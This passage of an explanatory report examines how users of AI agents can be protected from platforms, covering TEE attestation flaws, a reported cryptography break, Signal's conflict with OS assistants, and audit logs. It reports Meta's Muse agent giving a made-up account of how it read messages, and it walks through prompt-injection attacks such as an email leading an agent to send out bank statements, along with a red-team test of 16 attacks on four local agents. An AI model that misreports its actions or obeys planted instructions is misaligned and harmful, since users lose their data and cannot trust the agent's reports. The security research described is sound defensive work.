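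Designers try to prevent this by tying the attestation report to the phone's connection, such as by including a digest of the TEE's public key. Sardar's team tested seven ways of doing so, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affects WhatsApp's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast, and is officially rated high severity. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is adding mathematical proofs of security to its work on attested connections. SC Media's report appeared in July, three months after Trail of Bits described Meta's repairs, so a system can evidently go through a thorough audit and still have a weakness in the protocol it relies on.

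The user also depends on whoever writes and signs the software. Outsiders can inspect the published source code, but to be sure that the program matches it, they must be able to rebuild the program from that code and get an identical result. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward making this possible but had trouble achieving it fully. Meta also decides how outdated a processor may be, because WhatsApp's code sets the minimum patch level that a phone accepts.

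If the operator of the public log colluded with the software company, it could show one user's phone an entry for a malicious program and hide that entry from everyone else. Phones and researchers could detect this by comparing the entries they had seen, but only if somebody set up a way for them to do it.

### The dispute over encrypted messaging

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, doubts that TEEs can reconcile AI with secure messaging. In the EFF's *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from the mathematical guarantee that end-to-end encryption gives users against the company running the service. They find AI features less concerning if all the computing happens on the user's device. The problem arises when the device isn't powerful enough and a company's server has to do the work.

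*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, criticises Meta's Private Processing. It argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. It advises people who want AI in their chats to run it locally.

Trail of Bits is more optimistic and says TEEs can support private AI features as long as developers pay rigorous attention to the details. NEAR AI drew a similar conclusion from its breach. It kept its design, set out to examine the software inside its TEEs more strictly, and pointed out that its code and configurations are public.

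The two sides are partly comparing TEEs with different alternatives. A summary feature that runs in a TEE adds a new risk to an encrypted chat, whereas a hosted agent already reads its user's mail on the platform's machines, so moving it into a TEE reduces what the operator can see. The critics' case is therefore stronger against adding cloud AI to encrypted chats than against protecting an agent that would run in the cloud anyway. It still applies to the agent if the promise of protection leads the user to hand over data she would otherwise have kept on her own devices.

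The physical attacks support dkg's point about powerful operators. Meta possesses the servers, writes the app that checks them and chooses the software they run. To cheat, it would probably need several teams to cooperate, and it would risk exposure. These obstacles deter cheating, but they are weaker than the guarantee in ordinary encrypted messaging.

### A hijacked agent inside a sound TEE

Forough and colleagues point out a basic difference between agents and the cloud programs that TEEs were designed for. An ordinary program follows code that its developers wrote in advance and that stays separate from the data it processes, so measuring the code reveals a lot about what the program will do. An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, so a malicious email can change what the agent does without changing the measurement of its code.

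Suppose the bill-paying agent runs in a flawless TEE and may send email, because it sometimes has to query a bill. A thief sends it a message with instructions to forward last year's bank statements to "the electricity company's auditor". The agent writes the email inside the TEE and sends it over an encrypted connection to the user's mail provider, so the operator never sees the statements, but the provider delivers them to the thief.

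It may also have made the theft harder to notice, because any monitor that reads the email's contents now has to run inside a TEE too, as Omega's does.

Protected hardware also doesn't make the agent less likely to carry out harmful instructions. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. Putting the same agents in a TEE would not by itself change that figure. Stopping the email requires limits on whom the agent can write to or which data it can send.

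### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Everything so far assumes that nobody can break the underlying cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptography used to secure the internet. These flaws are mathematical and have always existed, so fixing one company's software won't remove them.

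The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. They also say the findings don't affect the *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now, finishing the critical systems first.

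They had told the US government before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of national security systems to speed up the same move. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) collects the early reactions, including a joint call by eight technology companies to switch as soon as possible. British officials confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography now in use, but they too saw no immediate threat.

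Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, the exact timing of the discoveries and the names of the algorithms. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST didn't name any algorithms in its 3 December statement either.

Outsiders have therefore looked for clues in the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, infers that 256-bit *elliptic curves* are broken or much weaker than experts believed. Many widely used signatures and encrypted connections rely on these mathematical structures. The NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but it didn't list RSA, the other common method. Valsorda also suspects that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

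Some second-hand reports support this. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, although he didn't know the details. Schneier thought the break almost certainly doesn't expose systems in operation. Valsorda suggests the attack may be so expensive that few organisations could afford it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who says his company received a briefing, advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing.

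Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious about reading the NSA's list this way. The agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm's absence doesn't mean it is insecure. The case against 256-bit curves is plausible, but it relies on an inference and an anonymous source.

The answer matters because nearly every design that protects a user from her platform uses digital signatures, key exchange or both. *Key exchange* lets two machines agree on a secret key over a connection that others can watch.

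| Protection | What it relies on | What an attacker could do if the algorithm failed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection from the phone to a TEE | Key exchange | Read the user's requests, including any recorded earlier |
| Attestation report | The chip maker's signature | Present an ordinary machine as a TEE |
| Payment approval or signed mandate | A signature from the user's device | Approve payments without her |
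| Software update or log entry | The signature of the software company or log operator | Make her devices accept malicious software |

Valsorda recommends replacing key exchange first. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it later. Someone who records a phone sending a year of email to a TEE might be able to read the email in the future, even if the TEE deleted its own copy immediately. Hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm, is already widely available for new connections.

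A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it, so old approvals don't face a similar risk. But signatures are harder to replace. A bank that accepted both old and new signatures would gain little, because an attacker could forge the old kind. The protection is complete only when the bank no longer trusts any vulnerable key, including the root keys used to certify other keys.

Many of those keys are in hardware. Petersson lists security keys, phones' secure chips and the chips that store computers' keys among the devices that depend on the cryptography now in doubt. The NSA advises organisations to identify equipment they can't patch, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its TEEs, but this may not help owners of existing processors.

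Some designs are probably less exposed because they don't need digital signatures, which the NSA's warning covers along with key exchange and certificates. Examples are a bank card reader that shares a secret key with the bank and a spending token whose restrictions the bank checks with its own key. However, an attacker might copy the token if the phone receives it over a connection with weak key exchange.

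There is some doubt about the replacement standards too. Days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break the standards but became somewhat less confident in their long-term security. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers called the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Valsorda finds it mildly reassuring that the AI companies examined these standards and found nothing worse. Designers would still be wise to make algorithms easy to replace, which is difficult when a key is built into a chip.

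Petersson advises people to treat P-256 as suspect and plan its replacement without panicking. He still considers a hardware security key one of the best defences. A user who went back from her key to texted codes would avoid an attack that perhaps a few organisations can carry out, but she would become vulnerable to one that her own agent could manage.

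## Is the user safer running the agent on their own device?

Many of the dangers of a hosted agent come from the company that runs it, so a user might prefer to run the agent herself. OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can use her files, command line, email and calendar. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

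### What changes when the agent moves home

If the agent and its model both run on the user's computer, no remote operator can read her mail while the agent works or switch models without telling her. No company holds a copy of her conversations that a court could order it to keep or that could pass to a new owner in a bankruptcy. She still has to trust whoever wrote the agent, the model and the operating system. She also loses the operator's security staff, who might spot a fraud that hits thousands of customers at once.

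An agent running on the user's own device can also reach more of her data and accounts. A hosted bill-paying agent can access the user's mailbox and any other accounts she has connected. On her laptop, it may also find her tax returns, her saved passwords, a browser logged in to her bank, and private messages that her computer has already decrypted. Running the agent locally protects her from a hostile operator but can make a hijacked agent more dangerous.

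Users of OpenClaw also install *skills*, add-ons that contain instructions and sometimes programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million of them. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in a February 2026 report cited by Pirch and colleagues.

### Whittaker's argument about encrypted messaging

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argues that agents with access to a whole device undo the protection of encrypted messaging. She told Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, that an agent that organises a user's life would need access to the user's Signal contacts and messages, and that attackers could exploit this access. She is most worried about agents built into operating systems.

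Whittaker (2026) explains in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that Signal has to show messages as readable text on a screen the operating system controls. Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini can now scan that screen to answer questions and carry out tasks. They may save the text to a database on the phone or send it to a remote server, and Signal has no control over it after that. Experts have examined Signal's code and proved properties of its encryption, but their work doesn't cover what another program does with the text on the screen. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* quotes her October 2026 warning of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer".

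Signal has always depended on the operating system, which could have copied the screen at any time, but an operating system that secretly copied private chats would have caused a scandal. Now that reading the screen is an advertised feature, outsiders have a much harder time telling misuse from normal operation. An agent that reads messages may also obey instructions planted in them, which ordinary screen-drawing software does not do.

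Another objection is that users agree to this access. Reuters tested Meta's Muse agent in November 2026 with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) reports that on Android, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages from notifications, without a direct connection to Signal. The iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

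A user who lets an agent see her notifications so that it can track a parcel may not realise that they also contain her private chats, even if Meta is right about the permissions. Muse's behaviour surprised some of Meta's own staff. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports internal posts about the agent reading Signal chats and posting bank balances.

Permissions stop some kinds of access. In September, a columnist said that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without his consent, which Meta denied. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) describes writing a test program that tried to read his own message database. The Mac blocked it because he hadn't granted the program access to the whole disk. When he tried to go through another program that had this access, he had to confirm the request. He couldn't establish what had happened on the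 columnist's machine, but concluded that Muse's first explanation of how it got the messages was made up. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's account of what it has read.

### Messages on other people's devices

A user who keeps agents off her own phone still sends messages to people who run agents on theirs. According to CircleID's article, a recipient's agent can read a message once it arrives, and the sender's privacy settings can't prevent this or show her that it has happened.

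Recipients could always show a message to somebody else, but they had to decide to do it. Now it may happen without their knowledge. In July 2025, according to the same article, Google switched on Gemini's access to WhatsApp for Android users without asking them. Many found out only when Google emailed them.

Groups are especially exposed because one member's device is enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the other 20 members of a group has a 10% chance of running an agent that reads the chat, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is

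1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. If better defaults cut each member's chance to 2%, the figure would still be about 33%. In March 2026 the digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) began a campaign about this danger to Signal groups, including those that track immigration raids.

The EFF wants companies to keep system-level AI out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. This would prevent accidental exposure, but the recipient could opt in without the sender's consent.

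### What apps and operating systems now offer

In November 2026, Signal began restricting the agents built into phones by blocking screenshots, the only tool it has. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) describes how the protection differs between operating systems.

| System | What Signal does | What the user can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
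| iPhone, iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default | Exclude Signal from Siri, from iOS 27.2 | An agent might read stored files instead |
| Android | Blocks screenshots once it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen | Turn on the block in advance, or turn off Gemini's automatic screen reading | Gemini has no setting for individual apps, and Signal can't detect assistants on every model |
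| Windows 11 | Has blocked screenshots by default since May 2025 | Leave the block on | An agent might read stored files instead |
| Mac | Has no reliable way to block screenshots | Exclude Signal from Siri | Other agents may still read the screen |

Signal added its screenshot blocker to the Windows app in response to Microsoft's Recall, which records the screen every few seconds. When Recall or the user tries to capture a Signal chat, the image is blank (SecurityWeek, *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart ‘Windows Recall’*).

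Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. It also stops people from taking their own screenshots, and anyone who turns it off for that reason exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own. It doesn't block the route through notifications that Muse used on Android. To block that, the user would have to stop her phone from showing message text in notifications.

Signal wants operating systems to let an app opt out of all AI access, including access through files and notifications, and to document what their agents do. Microsoft and Google declined to comment on Signal's announcement, and Apple didn't immediately respond (Smalley, 2026, *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*). Whittaker is cautiously optimistic because Apple and Google are talking to Signal.

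Apple has done the most so far. In October it added a setting that lets users choose apps that Siri can't read. In *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, Klosowski (2026) welcomes the setting because many AI features send data to the cloud, so messages may leave a phone without the user knowing. Bot Mutiny reports that Apple has also restricted the route that Muse used on Macs and introduced permissions specifically for agents.

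Google's clearest public position is about other companies' agents. The European Commission wants Android to give agents that users download the same kind of deep access as built-in ones, so that the downloaded agents can compete. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, object in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026) that any app could then get continuous access to the screen and microphone without vetting. They want Google and phone makers to have the final say over which agents qualify.

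The concern about hijacked agents is well founded, and scammers would surely try to talk people into installing such apps. But Google's vetting can't protect users from Google itself, and its proposal would leave Gemini's access as it is, even though Whittaker's complaint covers Gemini as well as Muse.

Microsoft wants both people and agents to use Windows, according to WinFuture's *Windows-Chef* (2026), and its approach is to contain the agents. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Execution Containers, which let an agent work without the full powers of the user's session. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and Windows blocks access to the rest. *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the stable version came out in October.

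This could help a great deal with hijacked agents, but the user depends on the developer to use the containers and keep the list short. Windows' consent screen is less precise. Mills (2026) reports in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* that users decide separately for each agent but must allow or deny access to six personal folders together. A user who wants an agent to read the bills in one folder therefore has to give it access to all six.

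### Four local agents under attack

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents that run on a user's machine to see how well each contains an attack. As in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they treated the model as untrusted and expected the software around it to enforce the rules.

- **OpenClaw** runs commands with the user's own powers. Its sandbox is off by default and it doesn't filter network traffic.
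- **IronClaw**, from NEAR AI, puts security first. It runs many tools in small sandboxes that can see only a working folder and contact only approved web addresses. Tools that it reaches through the Model Context Protocol run outside these sandboxes.
- **Nanobot** keeps its core program under 6,000 lines so that people can review it. Its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, but the researchers turned it on.
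- **NemoClaw**, from Nvidia, puts a whole copy of OpenClaw in a container. It prevents the agent from changing its own settings, keeps credentials out of the agent's direct reach and filters its network traffic.

All four feed trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, so a stranger's email can influence what the agent does with the next file it opens.

The researchers ran each agent in its own virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every test. They tried 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and others through messages to the agent. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what the agent did, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own report. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

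| What the attack tried to do | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run planted or downloaded commands | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross between users or skills, or alter memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact outside people or websites | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alter logs or evade audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
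| **Total successful** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. All five attacks on code, settings and secrets succeeded against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox, while at most one succeeded against each of the other agents. In those cases, small mistakes let attackers change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's hidden instructions.

No agent prevented one user from reading another's conversations, or an attacker from making it message a stranger. The leak between users matters less to someone who never shares her agent, but the unwanted messages matter to everyone because a hijacked agent could use them to send out whatever it has read.

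The totals are only a rough guide to which agent is safest. They count every attack equally, and four of the 16 didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features. The researchers tested versions from around April 2026 and told the developers what they had found, so some of the weaknesses may have been fixed. They mostly gave the agents harmful instructions directly, so the results show what happens once a model obeys an attacker, not how often models obey.

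A sandbox also can't protect the user if an attacker takes over the model that controls the agent. In August 2026 the security company Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw that made this possible. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, NemoClaw had exposed the program that runs the local model to other machines, and a malicious web page could use this to add hidden instructions to the model. The instructions would persist through restarts and new conversations, and the attacker could use all the agent's tools without leaving the sandbox. Nobody had reported a real attack at the time. Running the model locally kept users' data at home but also exposed them to this attack.

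### What a local model costs

A computer needs enough memory to hold the model. For a model with *P* parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in *b* bits, the memory in bytes is roughly

*P* × *b* / 8.

Pirch and colleagues mainly used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Its 122 billion parameters take up 244 GB of memory at 16 bits each, or 61 GB at 4 bits, though storing them at 4 bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The text the agent is working on needs additional memory.

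A laptop with 16 GB of memory might have 10 GB to spare, enough for a model with about 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A phone with 4 GB to spare could hold about 8 billion. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB, and therefore a server or several linked high-end machines. The strongest open-weight models tend to be among the largest, so a user with an ordinary laptop has to use a much smaller and generally less capable one. Her computer also has to be on when the agent needs to pay a bill.

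The choice of model affects security too. All 16 of Pirch and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw succeeded when it ran on Qwen, but only 5 did when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a remote model. They didn't rewrite the attacks for each model, and an attacker who did would probably have succeeded more often. The model made little difference to IronClaw, where seven attacks succeeded with Qwen and six with GPT-5.5. A user who moves to a weaker local model therefore has a greater need for software that restricts what the model can do.

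#### Mixing local and remote models

Many people who run an agent locally connect it to a remote model. At every step, the agent program sends the model the user's request, relevant memories, and the results of the tools it has used so far. If the agent opens ten emails, the model's provider receives all ten. The user's other files stay on her device, but she loses most of the secrecy she wanted from running the agent locally.

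She has also given the provider some control over her computer. The remote model chooses the commands, and the agent program runs them on the computer that holds her files. A hostile provider, or an intruder in its systems, could tell the agent to open her tax returns and include them in the next request. In this respect she could be worse off than with a fully hosted agent, which never had those files.

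A more careful arrangement would divide the work as CaMeL does. The remote model would receive only "pay this month's electricity bill" and write a plan, and a small local model would extract the amount and account number from the email. The provider would learn that she has an electricity bill but not what it says. A monitor on her computer would have to check the plan, because it could include a step that sends her mail elsewhere.

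This works for bills because the plan barely depends on the text. If she wants help contesting a wrong charge, the model that writes the letter has to read her emails about it. She must then either accept a weaker letter from the local model or let the provider see those emails.

### When the computer is no longer the user's end

Once an agent can see the screen and run commands with the user's permissions, she can no longer treat her computer as her own endpoint. Encryption protects her messages in transit, but somebody else may control the machine that receives them. That machine may display a false payment confirmation, and a bank can't treat a click on the confirmation as her approval, because the agent could have made the click. She needs some part of her equipment that the agent can't access.

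| Remedy | What keeps the agent out | How the agent might still get through | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate account on the same computer | The operating system's permissions | A flaw in the operating system, shared folders, or permission to control her screen | Little beyond setting it up |
| A virtual machine | A hypervisor, which gives the agent a simulated computer | A flaw in the hypervisor, or shared folders and clipboards | Memory, and more work to set up |
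| A second device | Separate hardware | The home network, or accounts that synchronise between devices | The price of the device |

A separate account keeps an ordinary hijacked agent away from the user's documents and Signal messages, as long as she hasn't given the agent administrator rights. But both accounts share one operating system, and a capable agent that found a flaw in it could take over the whole device.

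A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because the agent gets its own operating system. The user can also restore a clean copy, as Pirch and colleagues did between tests, which removes anything an attacker has planted inside. Restoring also erases the agent's record of which bills it has paid, unless she keeps that elsewhere. The agent has to run inside the virtual machine and her private work has to stay outside, because whoever controls the main system can usually read and alter the virtual machines on it.

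Openings in the barrier around the agent are a common weakness. NemoClaw's flaw arose because its agent ran in a container and needed to reach a model outside the container. A shared folder creates a similar weakness, since the agent could leave a harmful file there for the user to open.

A second device gives the clearest separation. The user could run the agent on an old laptop and keep her phone for private messages and payment approvals. She would lose much of the benefit if she installed Signal's desktop app on the laptop or signed in to a password manager that syncs all her passwords to it. She would also have to keep the phone's own assistant out of her messages.

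None of these remedies limits what the agent can do with the accounts she gives it. An agent on a separate laptop with access to her main mailbox can still request password-reset emails from her other services. She could instead give the agent the password to a second mailbox that receives only bills.

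## How can a user check what was done and stop it?

Wherever an agent runs, its user depends on it to report what it has done. If the bill-paying agent reports that it has paid the electricity company $80, the user needs evidence of the payment that a compromised platform could not have forged. If that evidence shows a theft, she needs a way to stop the agent without the platform's help.

### Records from the services themselves

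The bank has its own record of the payments it made, so a user can check them without relying on the platform by opening the bank's app on a phone that the agent can't access. Alerts are faster than statements. The bank can send one within seconds, when the user may still have time to cancel or dispute the payment. But if the bank sends alerts by email, an agent that manages her mailbox can delete them before she sees them. Alerts therefore have to go to a device or account that the agent can't access, and the bank should require approval from a trusted device before it changes where they go.

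The bank's record shows that $80 left the account, which doesn't prove that the bill is settled. If a thief sent a false bill for the usual amount, the alert will look ordinary. The electricity company's records would reveal the fraud, because they would still show $80 owing. As with the ARPANET's acknowledgements, only the recipient can confirm that the job is done. The user has to ask the company directly, such as through its app, and avoid any link or phone number that the agent supplies.

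Some records can safely travel through the platform. Suppose the bank signs a receipt for every payment and the agent passes the receipts to the user's phone. The phone checks each one with the bank's public key, so the platform can't alter an amount or forge a receipt. It could hold back the receipt for a payment to a thief, but if the bank numbers the receipts, the phone will detect that number 19 is missing between 18 and 20.

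The platform could still hide the most recent receipt without leaving a gap. To prevent this, the bank could sign a monthly count, such as "23 payments in March, last receipt number 41". If the count doesn't arrive on the first of the month, the phone tells the user to look in the bank's app.

Each service can confirm only what happened on that service. If the agent uses a scan of a user's passport to open an account at another bank, the user's own bank will have no record of it, and the user won't know which bank to ask.

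### Logs that the platform can't quietly rewrite

Services also can't see what the agent does between requests, such as which emails it reads before paying a bill. The platform can log this, but whoever controls the platform can edit an ordinary log. An *append-only log* makes such edits detectable.

The usual design is a *hash tree*. The platform computes a digest of each log entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one digest, the *root*, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so the user's phone can detect changes by storing just the root, typically 32 bytes.

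Suppose the log has eight entries, and the platform shows the user entry 3, a payment of $80. To prove that this entry is in the log, the platform also sends three digests: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The phone combines entry 3's digest with each of these in turn. If the result equals the stored root, the entry is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to this *inclusion proof*, so the proof for a log of *n* entries has about log₂ *n* digests. For a million entries, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

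The root changes as the log grows. Before the phone replaces its stored root, it can require a *consistency proof*, which is also short and shows that the new log begins with all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.

An operator can get around these proofs by keeping two logs. It might show the user a log without the theft and show her bank another in which she approved the payment. Each log is consistent, so neither the user nor the bank notices anything wrong. *Witnesses* make this much harder. A witness is an independent organisation that signs a new root only if the new log extends the one it signed before. The user's phone and the bank accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

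If a root needs signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting logs need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Public logs of server software need the same protection.

### What agent logs cost, and what they miss

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log designed for agents. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which policy checked it, whether a person approved it, what actually ran and what changed. Instead of using witnesses, the system publishes a root on a public blockchain after every 100 entries, and no details of the agent's actions appear there.

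In tests that mostly used simulated work, recording each action took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would produce less than 200 MB of log a year. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. Linking each entry to the previous one exposed every change of order and 90% of edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry was linked to it, but the hash tree caught those too. Neither technique could detect a second, conflicting log, but comparing the logs with the published roots exposed all ten conflicting logs.

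A log is also more useful if people can search it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check behind a harmful action, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of their structured log returned only the correct match.

Other systems have similarly low overhead. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports recording about 44,600 events per second on a single processor core. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, which keeps the log on the user's computer. The program that writes the log also checks the agent's permissions and numbers the entries consecutively. It takes less than 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action, and an inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries is 448 bytes long, or 14 digests. Zhang acknowledges that an intruder with full administrator rights could stop the program and rebuild the whole log. The user could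 detect this if her phone had regularly collected the roots.

Actions that were never recorded are harder to detect. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the consecutive numbers, but an action that bypassed the recorder never had a number, so it leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim to catch such actions. They also warn that once an intruder controls the machine, new entries may be false, so the log protects only entries made before the break-in.

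One improvement they suggest is to run the gateway to the agent's tools in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders can check that it is running unmodified software. The user can also compare the log with records from her services. If the bank has a receipt for a payment that isn't in the log, either the recorder has failed or someone has bypassed it.

### The precedent of verifiable voting

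Voters have a similar problem when they must trust results from machines they can't inspect. In one form of *end-to-end verifiable voting*, the machine encrypts the voter's choice and gives her a code that identifies the encrypted ballot. She can then cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal what it encrypted. The challenged ballot doesn't count, so she votes again.

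The machine has to fix the encrypted ballot before the voter chooses whether to challenge it, so it can't cheat only on the ballots that go unchecked. After the election, she can look in a public list for the code of the ballot she cast, and anyone can check that the announced total follows from the encrypted ballots. Microsoft's ElectionGuard software works this way, and Fulton, Wisconsin, used it in a 2020 primary election.

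A user can run the same kind of test on an agent by requiring its whole report before revealing which parts they will check. But anyone can recompute a vote total and get the one right answer, while two honest people might summarise a mailbox differently. Voters can also discard a challenged ballot, but a user can't make a payment as a test and then discard it.

Elections have another advantage because many voters share the checking. A machine that alters thousands of ballots will probably be caught even if only a few voters challenge it. The agent's user has to do all the checking herself, and a hostile operator may cheat only her. But she can keep receipts that would convince a bank or a court, whereas voting systems are usually designed to stop voters from proving how they voted, which discourages vote-buying.

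### Reports that no service can confirm

Suppose the user asks her agent to summarize 400 emails, and it leaves out her bank's warning about a login from a new device. The mail provider can confirm that it delivered 400 emails, but it can't judge whether the summary is fair.

She can make omissions easier to find by requiring the agent to write one line for each email, with the email's identification number. Her phone gets the list of numbers directly from the mail provider and checks whether the agent left any out. The agent might still describe the bank's warning as a newsletter, so the phone also picks some lines at random and shows her the original emails to compare.

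If a fraction *p* of the lines are false and she checks *k* random lines, the probability that she finds at least one false line is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If 5% of the lines are false, a user who checks 20 lines has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one false line, and checking 59 raises this to 95%. If only 1% are false, she needs to check 299 lines to reach 95%. Her chances are slightly better if the list is short, because she never checks the same line twice.

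Random checks are much worse at finding a single false line. If one of 400 lines is false, 20 checks have only a 5% chance of finding it, and a thief may need to hide only one warning. Her phone should therefore always show her certain emails, such as security warnings and notices of changed account numbers, whatever the agent reports about them.

The calculation assumes that the platform can't predict which lines she will check. If she always reads the first 20, a compromised agent can describe those honestly and lie about the rest. It can do the same if the platform's app chooses the sample. So her phone has to choose the lines at random, after the agent has delivered the full report, and fetch the originals without going through the platform.

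#### Planted secrets

Users can rarely tell whether someone has copied their data, but planting fake secrets in it sometimes reveals the copying. The security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone tried to use the keys, Dragos could work out which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak.

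OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many AI providers, removed three providers after the report. The company says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the endpoints through which providers offer their models, some as a precaution. The findings didn't show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

The method needed no access to the providers' systems. The evidence came from Amazon, where the thieves tried the keys. A user could similarly put a fake password in her mailbox and ask to be alerted if anyone uses it. But if no alert comes, she still can't be sure her mail is private, because a thief might copy all of it and never try the password.

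### Proof that the promised model ran

The user also can't see which model wrote an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a company that routes requests might secretly substitute another model to save money, or that an attacker might tamper with the output.

*Verifiable inference* addresses both. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short digest that fixes the model's weights (its parameters). With each answer, the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that a model with those weights produced it from the prompt. The user's device can check the proof with far less computation than running the model would take.

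These proofs used to be far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reported that published systems took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Part of this difference comes from how researchers count, because the 18-day estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, while one proof can cover thousands.

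Two systems from autumn 2026 make different compromises. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights, so companies could use it for models they keep secret. Sable (Solberg, 2026) checks more of each answer but could gradually leak the weights, so it suits models that anyone can download.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
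| What a proof checks | By default, one token after a passage of text | Every token of the answer, and the random choices between possible tokens |
| Time to make a proof | 71–93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the text | 41–50 times as long as running the same model |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents to prove a 4,096-token request. If the bill-paying agent needed 30 such requests for a task, the proofs would cost about $1.92 and occupy a graphics processor for about 46 minutes. That might be acceptable for a disputed payment, but it is a lot for an $80 bill.

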